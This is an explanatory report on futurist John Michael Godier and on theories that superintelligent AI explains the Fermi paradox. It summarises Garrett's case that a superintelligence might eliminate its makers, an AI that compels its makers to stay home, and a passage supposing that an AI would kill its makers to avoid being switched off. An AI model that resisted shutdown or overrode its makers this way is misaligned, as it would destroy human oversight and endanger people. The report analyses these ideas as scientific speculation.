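# John Michael Godier on superintelligence as a possible Great Filter

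## Who John Michael Godier is and what question he takes up

John Michael Godier is an American science fiction author and futurist who makes video essays about space, future technology and the possibility of advanced alien life. He also hosts *Event Horizon*, a show where he usually interviews scientists. In both, he returns to the question of why astronomers see no sign of other civilizations. One possible type of answer is that any civilization that advances far enough builds machines more intelligent than itself, and that this leads to the silence.

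Godier's novel *The Salvagers* came out in October 2013. According to the plot summary on Goodreads, a salvage captain four centuries from now finds a famous mining ship that vanished 200 years earlier with a dangerous secret aboard. *Supermind*, from June 2017, is closer to the subject of this report. According to the summary on SureShot Books, it opens in an age of biological augmentation and "post-humanity", with society in upheaval. A scientist named Greg Corbin, helped by a living supercomputer, wants to simulate the universe accurately enough to show humanity's past, present and future. Then his life falls apart, and he faces a decision that will determine the fate of someone he loves. In that summary, the supercomputer is a collaborator, with no hint that it is a threat. The author biography on the same page calls Godier an optimist who expects great things of the future and avoids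 the "cookie cutter dystopia". This is jacket copy and weak evidence of what he expects from AI, but it contrasts with the bleaker ideas he discusses.

His solo channel, which carries his name, offers "weekly documentary videos released randomly", according to the channel description reproduced on Invidious' *John Michael Godier* page. Wikipedia's *John Michael Godier* entry gives 481,000 subscribers for this channel and 325,000 for *Event Horizon* as of October 2025. It lists the Nobel-winning physicist Frank Wilczek, the NASA chief scientist James Green and the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb among *Event Horizon*'s guests. The episode list of *John Michael Godier's Event Horizon* is varied and includes project scientists from NASA missions, a congressman on UFO programs, and three hours of space facts to fall asleep to.

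Godier has given most of his views in videos and podcasts. The written record consists largely of titles and short episode descriptions, which give the guest and subject but seldom Godier's own conclusions, so the few articles that quote him directly are unusually important.

### The Fermi paradox

In 1950, over lunch at Los Alamos, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was, meaning extraterrestrials. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the apparent likelihood of alien civilizations and the lack of any sign of them. Most of the argument came after Fermi. Michael Hart reasoned in 1975 that since aliens are not here, they do not exist. Frank Tipler added in 1980 that self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material, could settle the galaxy in under 300 million years even at the speeds of existing spacecraft. According to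 Centauri Dreams' *The Fermi Question* (2015), the phrase "Fermi paradox" appeared in print only after Hart's paper, and the researcher Robert Gray would rather not use Fermi's name for the argument. Williams reported in *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life* (2026) that the Columbia astronomer David Kipping has extended Hart and Tipler's reasoning to cosmological scale.

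Its force comes from how quickly a civilization could spread through the galaxy compared with how long evolution takes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out the numbers in *Where Are They?* (2008). The galaxy has about 100 billion stars, and the observable universe has about as many galaxies. Many planetary systems are far older than ours. Probes traveling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years, and at a hundredth of it within perhaps twenty million, while evolution takes billions of years. Even if most aliens prefer to stay at home, a single civilization that chose otherwise, at any time in its history, would be enough to fill the galaxy, so an explanation of the silence has to cover the exceptions as well as the typical case.

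Some astronomers reject the premise and point out that the search has barely begun. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026), in *The Great Filter*, accept this point for faint or distant civilizations. But they think the puzzle remains, because observers would already have noticed an expansion across whole galaxies.

Godier gave his own answer in a debate with Fraser Cain, publisher of the astronomy site Universe Today, which released it as the podcast episode *Fermi Paradox* in July 2019. He knew of 75 proposed solutions. He had little patience with the Drake equation, astronomer Frank Drake's formula for estimating the number of civilizations by multiplying a chain of factors, because nobody can fill in enough of the numbers. He said he did not mind the proposal that life is common but rarely gets beyond simple cells, because it leaves a universe full of life in which intelligence occasionally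 appears. In a later email, quoted in Universe Today's *Fraser and John Michael Godier Debate the Fermi Paradox*, he summed up his view of intelligent life as "it's so rare that we'll never see it."

So in 2019, at least, Godier's preferred explanation was rarity. Machine superintelligence was one possibility on a long list.

### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson gave the puzzle the form in which most people now discuss it. Hanson (1998), in *The Great Filter*, starts from what he calls one data point: nothing in view looks colonized. He then lists nine steps on the way from dead matter to a civilization that spreads through space:

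1. a suitable star with suitable planets
2. a molecule able to copy itself, perhaps RNA
3. simple cells, like those of bacteria
4. complex cells, like those of plants and animals
5. sex
6. bodies made of many cells
7. large-brained animals that use tools
8. humanity as it is today
9. rapid settlement of the galaxy and beyond

Biologists have a plausible story for each of the early steps, and technological optimists have one for the last. If all these stories were right, we should see signs of many civilizations in the sky. We see none, so at least one step must be far less likely than it seems. Hanson calls whatever makes it so unlikely the Great Filter.

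Hanson treats most of the biological steps as trial and error. If a step succeeds at a constant rate *f*, the chance that it succeeds within a time *t* is 1 − e^(−*ft*), which is close to *ft* when the step is hard. He estimates that the history of life on Earth included up to nine hard steps, each of which took roughly 0.3 billion years. If the expected time for each step was really 30 billion years, each had about a 1% chance of happening as quickly as it did. If there is also a 1% chance of a suitable star and planet, and a 1% chance that a civilization like ours neither destroys itself nor permanently bans colonization, the eleven factors multiply to 10⁻²². As Wilman and colleagues note, the observable universe has around 10²² stars, so these odds would be enough to leave us alone in it.

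Hanson thinks that most of the filter lies in biology, yet in this example he still assumes that humanity has only a one in a hundred chance of getting through the last step.

Hanson found that the fossil record mostly cannot settle which of the old steps were hard by showing which took longest. In his example, someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and the expected times are 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the very rare cases where all five open within the hour, the first two take on average 0.0096 and 0.075 hours, the third takes 0.20, and the fourth and fifth take 0.24 each, although the fifth is ten times as hard as the fourth. A long wait therefore suggests that a step was hard but doesn't show how hard it was.

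This bears on the proposal that Godier said he did not mind. As far as anyone knows, complex cells evolved only once on Earth. Bostrom estimates that they appeared about 1.8 billion years after simple cells, and he counts the transition among the best candidates for a filter. The record is consistent with the transition having odds of one in a trillion, but also with odds that are merely poor, in which case most of the filter would lie elsewhere.

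The location of the Great Filter matters because astronomers' observations limit the combined probability of the steps before and after our stage. Let *N* be the number of stars, *p* the chance that a given star produces a civilization at our stage, and *q* the chance that such a civilization goes on to spread visibly through space. Since nobody has seen this happen, *N* × *p* × *q* cannot be much more than one. Suppose *N* is 10²². If *p* is 10⁻²², *q* can be as high as 1, and humans can infer nothing about their prospects from the silence. If *p* is 10⁻¹², about ten billion civilizations have reached our stage, and *q* can hardly be more than one in ten billion. Discoveries that raise estimates of *p* therefore make humanity's prospects look worse.

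This is why Bostrom hopes that probes will find Mars sterile. Independent life there, even extinct bacteria, would show that the first steps are easy and that the filter comes later. Fossils of something like a small mammal would place it later still, probably in our future. Bacteria alone would barely weaken the version that Godier found acceptable, in which simple life is everywhere and the barrier comes after it. If intelligence is rare because complex life is unlikely to evolve, humanity has already passed the main barrier. In that respect, his 2019 answer fits his author biography, which describes him as an optimist.

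A filter ahead of us would have to stop nearly every civilization. Bostrom rules out asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes because some civilizations would be lucky and escape them. He also rules out ordinary social collapse, because a thousand years of ruin is short compared with the age of the galaxy. He thinks the most likely candidate is a technology that virtually every advanced civilization discovers and that almost always leads to disaster. His list of dangers includes superintelligent AI with destructive goals, as well as nuclear war and engineered disease.

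People disagree about what to do with such a warning. Hanson believes that knowing of a filter ahead could help humanity take more care. Carl Shulman, in a 2012 reply quoted in the EA Forum entry on the Great Filter, argued that other civilizations presumably worked out the same thing and failed anyway, so a precaution that anyone would think of probably does not work. Universe Today's write-up of the Godier–Cain debate used the same observation to cast doubt on the filter itself, arguing that if humans can foresee these dangers, so can others, and with enough commitment some would find a way past them. Shulman's argument works only if there is independent reason to think the filter lies in the future, and the silence alone is not such a reason.

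### Superintelligence, the singularity and three answers

A superintelligence is a machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The singularity, the subject of one of Godier's videos, is a point at which machines improve themselves so fast that humans can no longer foresee or direct the result. Engineers could build a superintelligence without a singularity if they worked slowly and kept it under control at each stage.

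Hanson's essay discussed intelligent machines as colonists. He thought small, fast, self-reproducing machine intelligences might be possible within a few centuries, which would make space easier to settle and the silence harder to explain. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, restates the paradox as the question of why we see no machines colonizing the galaxy. His answer is that machines never become conscious, remain tools, and stop when their makers die out. The answers that give machines a larger role fall into three groups.

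One possibility is that superintelligent AIs destroy the civilizations that build them. Michael Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, proposes that AI advances much faster than spaceflight, so a civilization develops superintelligence while it still lives on one planet. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) presents this as a limit on how long any technological civilization lasts. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) points out that a filter striking after a civilization has self-replicating probes would not explain the Fermi paradox, since the probes would carry on without their makers. Katja Grace objected in 2010 that an AI able to destroy its makers could itself expand and be seen, and Garrett's proposal needs some reason why that does not happen.

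The second answer is that the machines outlive their makers and stay quiet, leaving a post-biological civilization, one whose thinking members are machines or uploaded minds. Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that as AI takes over strategic decisions, it may abandon galactic expansion because the project rested on prestige and romance. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026), Sergey Ivliev accepts this account of human motives but doubts that every machine would stay at home, because what is rational depends on the goal. He expects at least quiet probes or archives. Bostrom raises the same doubt about stay-at-home aliens, and it applies equally to machines.

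In the third answer, the machines destroy others. They are berserkers, self-replicating probes that wipe out life or civilizations, an idea Godier and Cain touched on in 2019. This answer doesn't require every civilization to behave alike, since one population of such probes could silence a whole galaxy. Wilman and colleagues describe the scenario as consistent with all the evidence and oddly neglected since David Brin's work on it in 1983. But Earth's survival still needs explaining, and the usual explanation is that the probes have not arrived yet.

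## Superintelligence as the Great Filter

Godier made a video on whether an inevitable AI singularity could explain the Fermi paradox. The science fiction site SFcrowsnest posted it with a short summary titled *Does an inevitable A.I. Singularity explain the Fermi Paradox?* In the summary, the members of a civilization that reaches the singularity give up their bodies, live on as purely digital beings and leave no trace. The summary presents this as one plausible explanation among others. SFcrowsnest wrote the summary, so it doesn't establish whether Godier finds the idea convincing.

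The Lifeboat Foundation reposted Godier's description of another solo video, *The Missing Aliens AI Suppression Hypothesis*. He calls it an exploration of whether a civilization's AI "convinces or compels them to not attempt interstellar travel" for reasons of its own. In this scenario, the AI's makers may survive indefinitely but stay at home. The description doesn't commit him to the hypothesis. clip.africa's *where is everyone?*, a download page for one of his long compilations, also lists *The Great Filter Is Near*, *Technological Extinction* and *The Road to Intelligence Leads to Extinction*. The page doesn't name who made them, so they are not evidence of what Godier thinks.

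The Great Filter could be AI killing its makers, or the makers becoming digital and dropping out of sight. In Overcoming Bias' *Our Likely Future Filter*, Hanson describes the filter as blocking a civilization "easily seen from far away", and neither a dead civilization nor one that moves into a few quiet computers ever becomes easy to see. Both outcomes lower *q*, the chance that a civilization at our stage goes on to spread visibly through space, so the silence is not evidence for one over the other. A low *q* means that humans will probably die out if AI kills its makers, but it is compatible with a long and pleasant future if civilizations go digital.

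Hanson argues in the same post that a filter still ahead of us would be a different kind of step from the biological ones. Life passed those by trial and error over hundreds of millions of years, whereas a civilization passes or fails a future step once, within a cosmically short time. Superintelligence fits this description, but Hanson's best guess for a future filter is a stable, restrictive world government. The AI in Godier's suppression video would amount to such a government if it ruled everyone and never eased its restrictions.

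### Garrett's argument

In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) makes the fullest scholarly case that AI destroys the civilizations that develop it. He assumes that other technical civilizations arise in the Milky Way and develop AI, and later superintelligence, early in their technical history.

AI could destroy a civilization before it becomes superintelligent. If rival groups build AI into their weapons and military decisions, the machines could act faster than anyone intended, and a conflict could escalate into something like global thermonuclear war, destroying both the civilization and its machines. If a civilization avoids this and reaches the singularity, its machines no longer need it. A superintelligence might see its makers as a nuisance that uses up energy and space, and could eliminate them, for example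 with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with the machines would save anyone, because he thinks a superintelligence would gain little from bodies that need complicated upkeep, process information poorly and soon decline.

Living on several planets would spread the risk. Settlements could test new AI systems in isolation, and if AI destroyed one settlement, the others could learn from the failure. But Garrett thinks civilizations run out of time to settle other planets. Progress in AI depends mostly on computation and data, while spaceflight is limited by energy, materials and a harsh environment. He thinks the singularity could be a few decades away, and a self-sustaining human presence on other planets many decades or even centuries. He expects other civilizations to face the same gap, so he estimates that a communicating civilization lasts 100 to 200 years. In *AI may be to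 blame for our failure to make contact*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, he shortens this to less than 100 years, counting from 1960, when humans became able to exchange signals between the stars, to 2040, his estimated date for superintelligence.

Settlements may not help much against a superintelligence. They would protect a species from a nuclear war at home, and perhaps from a virus. But one reader of Centauri Dreams commented that superintelligent machines would reach any colony before the colonists did, because machines can withstand greater acceleration.

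The race between AI and spaceflight also changes if the travelers are machines, which might establish themselves in space well before people do. A disaster early enough to prevent human settlement could then come too late to stop the machines. SpaceX's plans illustrate how this might happen. According to *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, the company unveiled a satellite in June 2026 that would serve as an orbital data center, with about 120 kilowatts of computing, and planned to seek permission for up to a million of them. Ivliev treats such plans as commercial ambitions that may not work out.

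### The Drake equation with short-lived civilizations

Garrett uses the Drake equation to estimate what such short lifetimes would mean for a search. The number of communicating civilizations in the galaxy, *N*, is the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by their average lifetime, *L*. He puts the astronomical factors (star formation, planets, suitable environments) at about 0.1 a year and the combined chance of life, intelligence and technology at an optimistic 0.1. Together these give a rate of 0.01 a year, or one new civilization per century, so *N* = 0.01 × *L*. If each lasts 100 to 200 years, the galaxy contains one or two at a time.

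The effect is easier to see in a more crowded galaxy. If one new civilization appears every year, a hundred times Garrett's rate, and each lasts 200 years, about 200 exist at once. The disk of the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so its area is 7.9 billion square light-years, or 39 million for each civilization. A square of that size has sides of about 6,300 light-years, so neighbors are typically some 6,000 light-years apart. Conversation is impossible because a signal takes about 6,000 years to cross that distance, thirty times as long as its senders last. At Garrett's rate, with two civilizations in the galaxy, the same calculation gives a spacing of about 60,000 light-years.

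However, astronomers could still detect a civilization that had died. Its signals keep traveling as a shell of radio waves 200 light-years thick, which takes 200 years to pass Earth. If civilizations have appeared at a steady rate for the past 100,000 years, Earth should be inside about 200 such shells today, as many as there are living civilizations. The signals would be hard to find because only one in 500 million of the galaxy's 100 billion stars would be a source. Garrett adds that radio leakage like Earth's would be very hard to pick up even from nearby stars, and that today's large telescopes cover very little of the sky at a time.

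The failure of radio searches so far is therefore consistent with a lifetime of 100 to 200 years, but also with much longer ones. Garrett notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude below 0.1 for the chances of life, intelligence and technology. If the combined figure is 0.0001, civilizations could last 10,000 years and the average number in the galaxy would still be only 0.1. Godier preferred this explanation, rarity, in 2019, and it doesn't require AI to destroy civilizations. The search results don't favor Garrett's lifetime over this alternative, so his figure rests on his forecasts for AI and spaceflight.

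Garrett has since shown that civilizations could survive and still be just as hard to find. Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, replaces the lifetime *L* with a detection window, the period in which a civilization uses technology that we can detect. He assumes that a civilization's technological level *K* grows exponentially at a rate *α*. Its signals are too weak to notice below a level *K*min, and above *K*max it uses methods that we cannot observe. The window then lasts

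*τ* = ln(*K*max / *K*min) / *α*

Garrett supposes that a technology improves a millionfold between the two levels, which makes the logarithm about 14. If a civilization's technology doubles every 100 years, it remains detectable for about 2,000 years. A doubling time of 25 years shortens this period to 500 years, and a doubling time of five years shortens it to 100. A post-biological civilization that doubles its technology every year would be detectable for about 20 years, even if it lasted for eons. The millionfold figure is a guess, but raising it to 10¹⁵ would make the detectable period only two and a half times as long.

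The Drake equation again gives one or two detectable civilizations if a civilization's lifetime is replaced with a detectable window of 100 to 200 years. Garrett calls this a "transcendence filter" and presents it as an alternative to explanations based on rarity and self-destruction. The idea is close to SFcrowsnest's summary of Godier's video, though going digital is only one of the ways Garrett lists that a civilization could become undetectable.

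This model does not account well for exceptions. Garrett points out that searches would tend to find slow-growing civilizations. If one civilization in ten doubled its technology every century and the other nine every five years, the slow ones would make up more than two thirds of those detectable at any moment. He also concedes that automatic beacons could run for millennia after their makers had moved on to other methods, and that an advanced AI might build better beacons instead of abandoning radio. Huge structures around stars could last for millions of years, and he recommends looking for them. His model therefore explains the absence of radio signals better than the absence of such structures.

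### The machines that remain

The main objection to Garrett's 2024 argument is Katja Grace's point that an AI able to destroy its makers could itself spread and be seen. The same point appears in Centauri Dreams' discussion of the paper. Garrett grants that a post-biological civilization would be especially well adapted to space and could spread throughout the galaxy. He takes the absence of such civilizations as further support for a filter that acts within a few centuries. The absence does support some kind of filter, but an AI that destroyed its makers would still exist and be better able to colonize space than they were, unless something stopped it too.

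Even slow machine probes could fill the galaxy in a small fraction of its age. In the simulations of *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020), AI comes to dominate the Milky Way in most runs and spreads orders of magnitude faster than the species that built it. The paper's answer to the Fermi paradox is that such an AI would see humans as neither a threat nor a resource, and would ignore or study them. This could explain why no machines have contacted us, but a galaxy full of them should still be visible.

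Garrett's numbers make the objection harder to answer. One new civilization per century adds up to 50 million over five billion years, about half the age of the galaxy. Since the machines of a single civilization could fill the galaxy, any explanation for their absence must hold for nearly all of these civilizations. With the lower figure of 0.0001 for life, intelligence and technology, there would have been only 50,000 civilizations. The absence of machines would then be easier to explain, but only because the rarity of civilizations would account for much of it.

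One reply is that the machines die too. Garrett's nuclear war would kill them, but his engineered virus would leave them unharmed. A superintelligence that planned to kill its makers would presumably first make sure that its power stations and chip factories could run without them. The machines are much more likely to die if the disaster comes earlier, while they still depend on people. In that case, a war that AI made faster or worse destroys the civilization before it reaches superintelligence. Like any social collapse, such destruction would be a Great Filter only if it were permanent in every case.

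In Dougan's version, populations shrink until nobody is left to run the machines, with no need for a war. This assumes that no civilization ever leaves behind machines that can maintain and copy themselves. Dougan's reason is that machines never become conscious, but a self-replicating probe would need instructions, materials and energy, not consciousness. Its makers could supply the instructions before they died out.

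Another reply is that the machines have no wish to expand. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, the astronomers Martin Rees and Mario Livio suggest that human intelligence may be a brief phase before machines take over, and they have proposed that AI need not follow the evolutionary drive to spread. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, an online essay, objects that an AI aggressive enough to kill its makers would probably have some interest in expanding afterward. The essay concludes that either such AIs destroy themselves along with their makers, or humanity is the first species in the galaxy to get this far.

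The objection is serious. A machine might kill its makers only to stop them from switching it off, and have no further goals once it was safe. But this answers the objection only if every superintelligence is like this, whatever its makers built it to do, and every copy and successor stays that way for billions of years. Godier's suppression hypothesis requires something similar, since an AI that kept its makers at home would also have to stay there itself, or at least travel without being noticed.

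Energy is unlikely to hold the machines back. Ivliev calculates that a ten-kilogram probe moving at 1% of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 12.5 gigawatt-hours. A large power station of one gigawatt produces that much in about half a day, although a real launch would need more because some energy would be wasted. A civilization launching one probe a year would take about 10,000 years to send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years.

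The machines might also hide. A commenter at Centauri Dreams doubted that this would be easy, because a civilization would have to conceal every artifact from every means of surveillance. By the time a superintelligence existed, its makers would also probably have been leaking radio signals for decades, and it couldn't take those back. Any large use of energy produces waste heat too, so a small machine civilization could hide more easily than one that had spread to many stars. Hiding works as a general explanation only if every surviving superintelligence has a reason to conceal itself and does it well.

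These replies can be combined, so no single one has to cover every civilization. Some machines may die with their makers while others stay at home or hide. Even so, almost all of the 50 million civilizations would have to fit at least one reply. The most obvious reason to hide is fear of being found by something dangerous, which would mean that at least some machines travel between the stars.

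## Machine civilizations that stay silent and machines that kill

If machines outlive their makers and some of them travel, they might still go unseen because they do little, because they are dormant, or because killer machines, known as berserkers, have silenced everyone else. Godier has written little about this. clip.africa lists two more titles that sound relevant, *The AI Farm Hypothesis* and *All Alien Civilizations Become Nanotechnological*, again without an author or description. He has no known video on dormant civilizations, and his only known discussion of berserkers is the brief exchange with Cain in 2019. The arguments in this section therefore come from other people.

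### Post-biological civilizations

In SFcrowsnest's summary of Godier's singularity video, whole civilizations become digital. The historian of science Steven Dick, the astronomer Seth Shostak and the philosopher Susan Schneider consider something like this normal. They expect the most advanced aliens to be machines, because the biological phase of a technological civilization is probably short. Schneider thinks the transition may take just a few hundred years, judging from humans, the only example available. The machine phase that follows has no obvious limit on its length.

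Suppose a civilization has technology for 300 years before machines succeed it, and the machines last a million years. At any moment, machine civilizations would outnumber biological ones by more than 3,000 to one. Even if only one civilization in a thousand survived the transition, machine civilizations would still outnumber biological ones by about three to one.

This argument is about what aliens are like, and on its own it makes the silence harder to explain. Long-lived machines would grow in number over time and have longer to be noticed. They could also spread more easily. Astronomy (2016) pointed out that living explorers need temperate worlds, where they might still meet lethal alien biology, whereas machines could get their raw materials from common asteroids.

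John Smart's transcension hypothesis offers a reason for them to stay put. Advanced civilizations, he proposes, turn inward toward ever denser and more efficient computation. Ivliev objects in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* that a civilization could do nearly all its thinking at home and still want copies elsewhere. He writes the condition for sending them as

*pV* > *c*

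where *p* is the chance per billion years of a disaster that destroys a civilization living in one place, *V* is the value it puts on its survival and knowledge, and *c* is the cost of the backups as a fraction of its energy budget. The cost is tiny. For a civilization running on 10¹⁶ watts, launching one of Ivliev's ten-kilogram probes every year would take about one part in seven billion of its energy. If it valued its survival as highly as its whole energy budget, the backups would be worthwhile even at a risk of one in a billion.

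The inequality leaves out the danger from the backups. Carl Sagan and William Newman warned in 1983 that self-replicating probes could spread through the galaxy like an infection. Ivliev replies that a careful civilization would limit each probe to two or three copies and keep the power to shut them down. But that power weakens with distance. If a probe 100 light-years away malfunctioned, its report would take 100 years to arrive, and the order to stop would take another 100 to reach it. A civilization could reasonably fear its own copies more than a disaster at home, though others might judge differently.

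Ivliev's own answer is a filter that comes before what he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry, the stage at which machines can build, repair and extend industry away from the home planet with little biological help. He guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from that stage. Civilizations past it would expand quietly, using small probes that hibernate for long periods and carry archives, genomes or embryos. Universe Today's *The Rise of Space AI Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* emphasizes these quiet survivors. But Ivliev argues in the paper that even quiet probes should have reached the solar system by now, so the simplest explanation is that no old civilization within reach ever got to that stage.

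This conclusion depends on the absence of alien artifacts near Earth, and few people have looked for any. According to Centauri Dreams (2026), in the early 1980s Robert Freitas made visual observations of the Lagrange points, where a small object can keep its position relative to two larger bodies. Ivliev would also search the Moon, the asteroids and other stable orbits. James Benford and John Gertz, who have both advocated searching for nearby probes, have been guests on *Event Horizon*. Ivliev concedes that a small, inactive artifact could be very hard to detect. The evidence against quiet machines is therefore much weaker than the evidence against civilizations that use the energy of whole galaxies. Astronomers have searched infrared surveys for the waste heat of such civilizations without finding a clear case.

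### The aestivation hypothesis

Machines that want to compute as much as possible might have a reason to do almost nothing for now. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) propose that advanced civilizations expand early, secure the matter they want, and then lie dormant until the universe is colder. The researchers call this the aestivation hypothesis, after animals that sleep through hot summers.

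The argument starts from a limit named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. To erase a bit, a computer resets a memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 to a known value. This removes entropy, a measure of disorder, from the memory, and the second law of thermodynamics requires at least as much entropy to appear somewhere else. If it leaves as heat into surroundings at temperature *T*, the erasure costs at least

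*E* = *kT* ln 2

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The background radiation left over from the early universe is now at about 3 K, three degrees above absolute zero. At that temperature, one joule pays for about 3.5 × 10²² erasures. The radiation cools as the universe expands, and in about 1.4 trillion years the temperature will reach a floor of some 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. One joule will then pay for about 4 × 10⁵² erasures, roughly 10³⁰ times as many.

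A computer can avoid most erasures by keeping its intermediate results and then running the steps backward to clear them. It still has to correct errors and prepare new memory, so even a very efficient civilization gradually uses up its energy. By this reasoning, the Earth's mass, turned into energy in the far future, would power more computation than the whole observable universe could today.

The full gain of 10³⁰ would be very hard to achieve, because close to the final temperature a civilization the size of a galaxy supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from a single erasure. Sandberg and colleagues consider a working temperature of about 10⁻⁸ K more realistic. The background will get that cold in around 270 billion years, and the gain over today would be about 300 million times.

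For this to explain the silence, some civilizations must have matured long before humanity, spread widely, held their territory against others, and coordinated well enough that everyone waited. They must also be undetectable while they wait. They would lose little by letting the stars burn, since a star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into radiation over its lifetime. But the expansion of the universe is carrying most galaxies permanently out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilization could increase the long-term mass of its supercluster by a few orders of magnitude by bringing in matter from outside. Moving that matter would turn a fraction of the mass of entire galaxies into radiation, and astronomers see no sign of this.

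They conclude that any sleepers nearby either care only about their own region or don't mind their colonies losing touch with one another. Colonies spread everywhere could each use the matter around them. A civilization confined to one supercluster is harder to understand, because it would wait hundreds of billions of years to get more from its energy while letting perhaps a thousand times as much matter drift away. A post on the forum mirror GreaterWrong, also titled *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, makes a similar objection on a smaller scale, that sleepers should still want to gather stars that might escape from galaxies and to collect cosmic dust.

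The more damaging objection is to the physics. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accept Landauer's limit but deny that the entropy has to go into the background radiation. Bennett, a pioneer of the physics of computation, and his coauthors point out that it can go into any matter that has not yet reached equilibrium, and today's universe is full of such matter. A computer uses up negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. Erasing one bit of error takes one bit of negentropy, whatever the background temperature.

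A civilization might have two identical blocks, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K, that each warm by one degree for every joule they receive. An engine driven by the heat flowing between them can power memory erasures, with the entropy from the memory going into the colder block, until both blocks reach 250 K. Their combined entropy has then risen by ln(250² / (400 × 100)), or about 0.45 joules per kelvin, which is enough for nearly 5 × 10²² erasures. This number doesn't depend on the background temperature, so waiting a trillion years would not increase it. Together, the blocks also still contain all their original heat, which the civilization can use later when the sky is colder.

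Waiting does help once everything within reach has settled at the same temperature. Suppose that temperature is *T*₀ and the matter has a heat capacity *C*. The number of erasures it can still power against a background at temperature *T* is

*N* = (*C* / (*k* ln 2)) × (*T*₀/*T* − 1 − ln(*T*₀/*T*))

When *T* is very small, *N* is nearly proportional to 1/*T*, the gain that Sandberg and colleagues describe. Even then, a civilization could put off the need to wait by building large containers that trap some of the background radiation. The civilization still controls any entropy it puts into the trapped radiation, so it loses nothing it could have gained later. It runs out of such options only once it controls all the matter it can reach.

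A civilization that wants to compute therefore has good reason to take over as much of the universe as it can and no reason to delay using what it already has, which is close to the opposite of what the hypothesis requires. Bennett and colleagues caution that their model treats the background as infinite and leaves out some effects of cosmic expansion, which might undermine both their argument and the one they criticize.

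Machines still have a reason to compute slowly. Hanson explains in Overcoming Bias' *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that the negentropy an operation uses is roughly inversely proportional to the time allowed for it. Slow machines might be faint, but Hanson expects them to start computing as soon as possible and to stay active enough to defend themselves. Civilizations could also sleep for reasons unrelated to physics. But the hypothesis was appealing because it gave very different civilizations the same reason to wait, and the rebuttal removes that reason.

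### Berserkers

Sleeping civilizations would need guards. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that autonomous systems could stop newcomers from wasting resources, perhaps by banning self-replicating probes. Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Where are the aliens?*, introduce an interview with Sandberg by warning that breaking the sleepers' rules could be "our last action as a species". Most explanations of the silence have difficulty accounting for exceptions, but these guards would stop any civilization that tried to behave differently. Berserkers would also stop such civilizations, though they would have no sleepers to protect.

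The name comes from Fred Saberhagen's fiction. His machines sterilize planets just as advanced life begins to appear (Centauri Dreams, *Why Fill a Galaxy with Self-Reproducing Probes?*, 2022). Brin, a physicist and novelist whom Godier has interviewed, proposed a version in 1983 in which the probes home in on radio transmissions, so civilizations die soon after discovering radio.

Hart's estimate, given in Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), is that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach the whole galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years. The berserkers' builders may have lived in another galaxy. Sandberg and colleagues think a billion-year head start would be plenty to dominate the local supercluster.

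The main difficulty is that killer machines this fast should have reached Earth by now, yet Earth is still inhabited. According to Centauri Dreams, this probably means there are no berserkers nearby, but they may just not consider humans advanced yet.

The strength of the objection depends on what the machines respond to. If they attack any living planet, the idea fails unless they appeared very recently, because life on Earth is more than a thousand times older than Hart's upper limit. If they respond only to radio, human survival is much weaker evidence against the idea. Strong transmissions from Earth began about 90 years ago. A berserker *d* light-years away would receive them after *d* years and, at a tenth of the speed of light, take another 10*d* years to arrive. At 11*d* years in total, only machines within about 8 light-years could be here already. By Ivliev's count, only five or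 six star systems are that close.

The berserkers can't be too far away either, or their targets would launch probes before the berserkers arrived. If humans are 50 to 200 years from launching interstellar probes, as Ivliev guesses, the gap between their first strong transmissions and their first probes will be roughly 140 to 290 years. A berserker would have to start from within 13 to 26 light-years to get here in time. If each one guarded a region 26 light-years in radius, covering the disk of the galaxy, taken as 1,000 light-years thick, would require somewhat more than 100 million berserkers. Self-replicating machines could reach that number, since Ivliev calculates that even limited copying could produce between a million and a billion probes in a few million years.

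Some berserkers could therefore silence the galaxy without having reached Earth yet. For machines travelling at half the speed of light, the limits are looser, and the nearest one could be anywhere from 30 to almost 100 light-years away. Felton (2022) warns in *The Berserker Hypothesis* that human destruction is imminent if the idea is correct. This is a fair reading for machines that respond to radio, since they would have to arrive within about the next 200 years to stop humanity from spreading.

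However, it is hard to see why the builders would leave such gaps. A machine in every system could attack long before its target was able to spread, and it wouldn't need to detect faint signals from other stars. Garrett's point about radio leakage also applies to distant berserkers, which would need large receivers or would respond late. The most effective arrangement would already have put a machine in the solar system, so human survival is stronger evidence against the berserkers that would be best at keeping the galaxy quiet than against less effective ones.

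The machines would also have to keep the same purpose through many generations of copying. A variant that spent less effort on hunting and more on reproduction would leave more descendants, which might eventually consume enough material and energy for astronomers to notice. Good error correction could prevent this. The builders would then have to be careful enough to control their machines' copying for millions or even billions of years, yet willing to release machines that might one day turn on them.

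## Godier's interviews on AI and superintelligence

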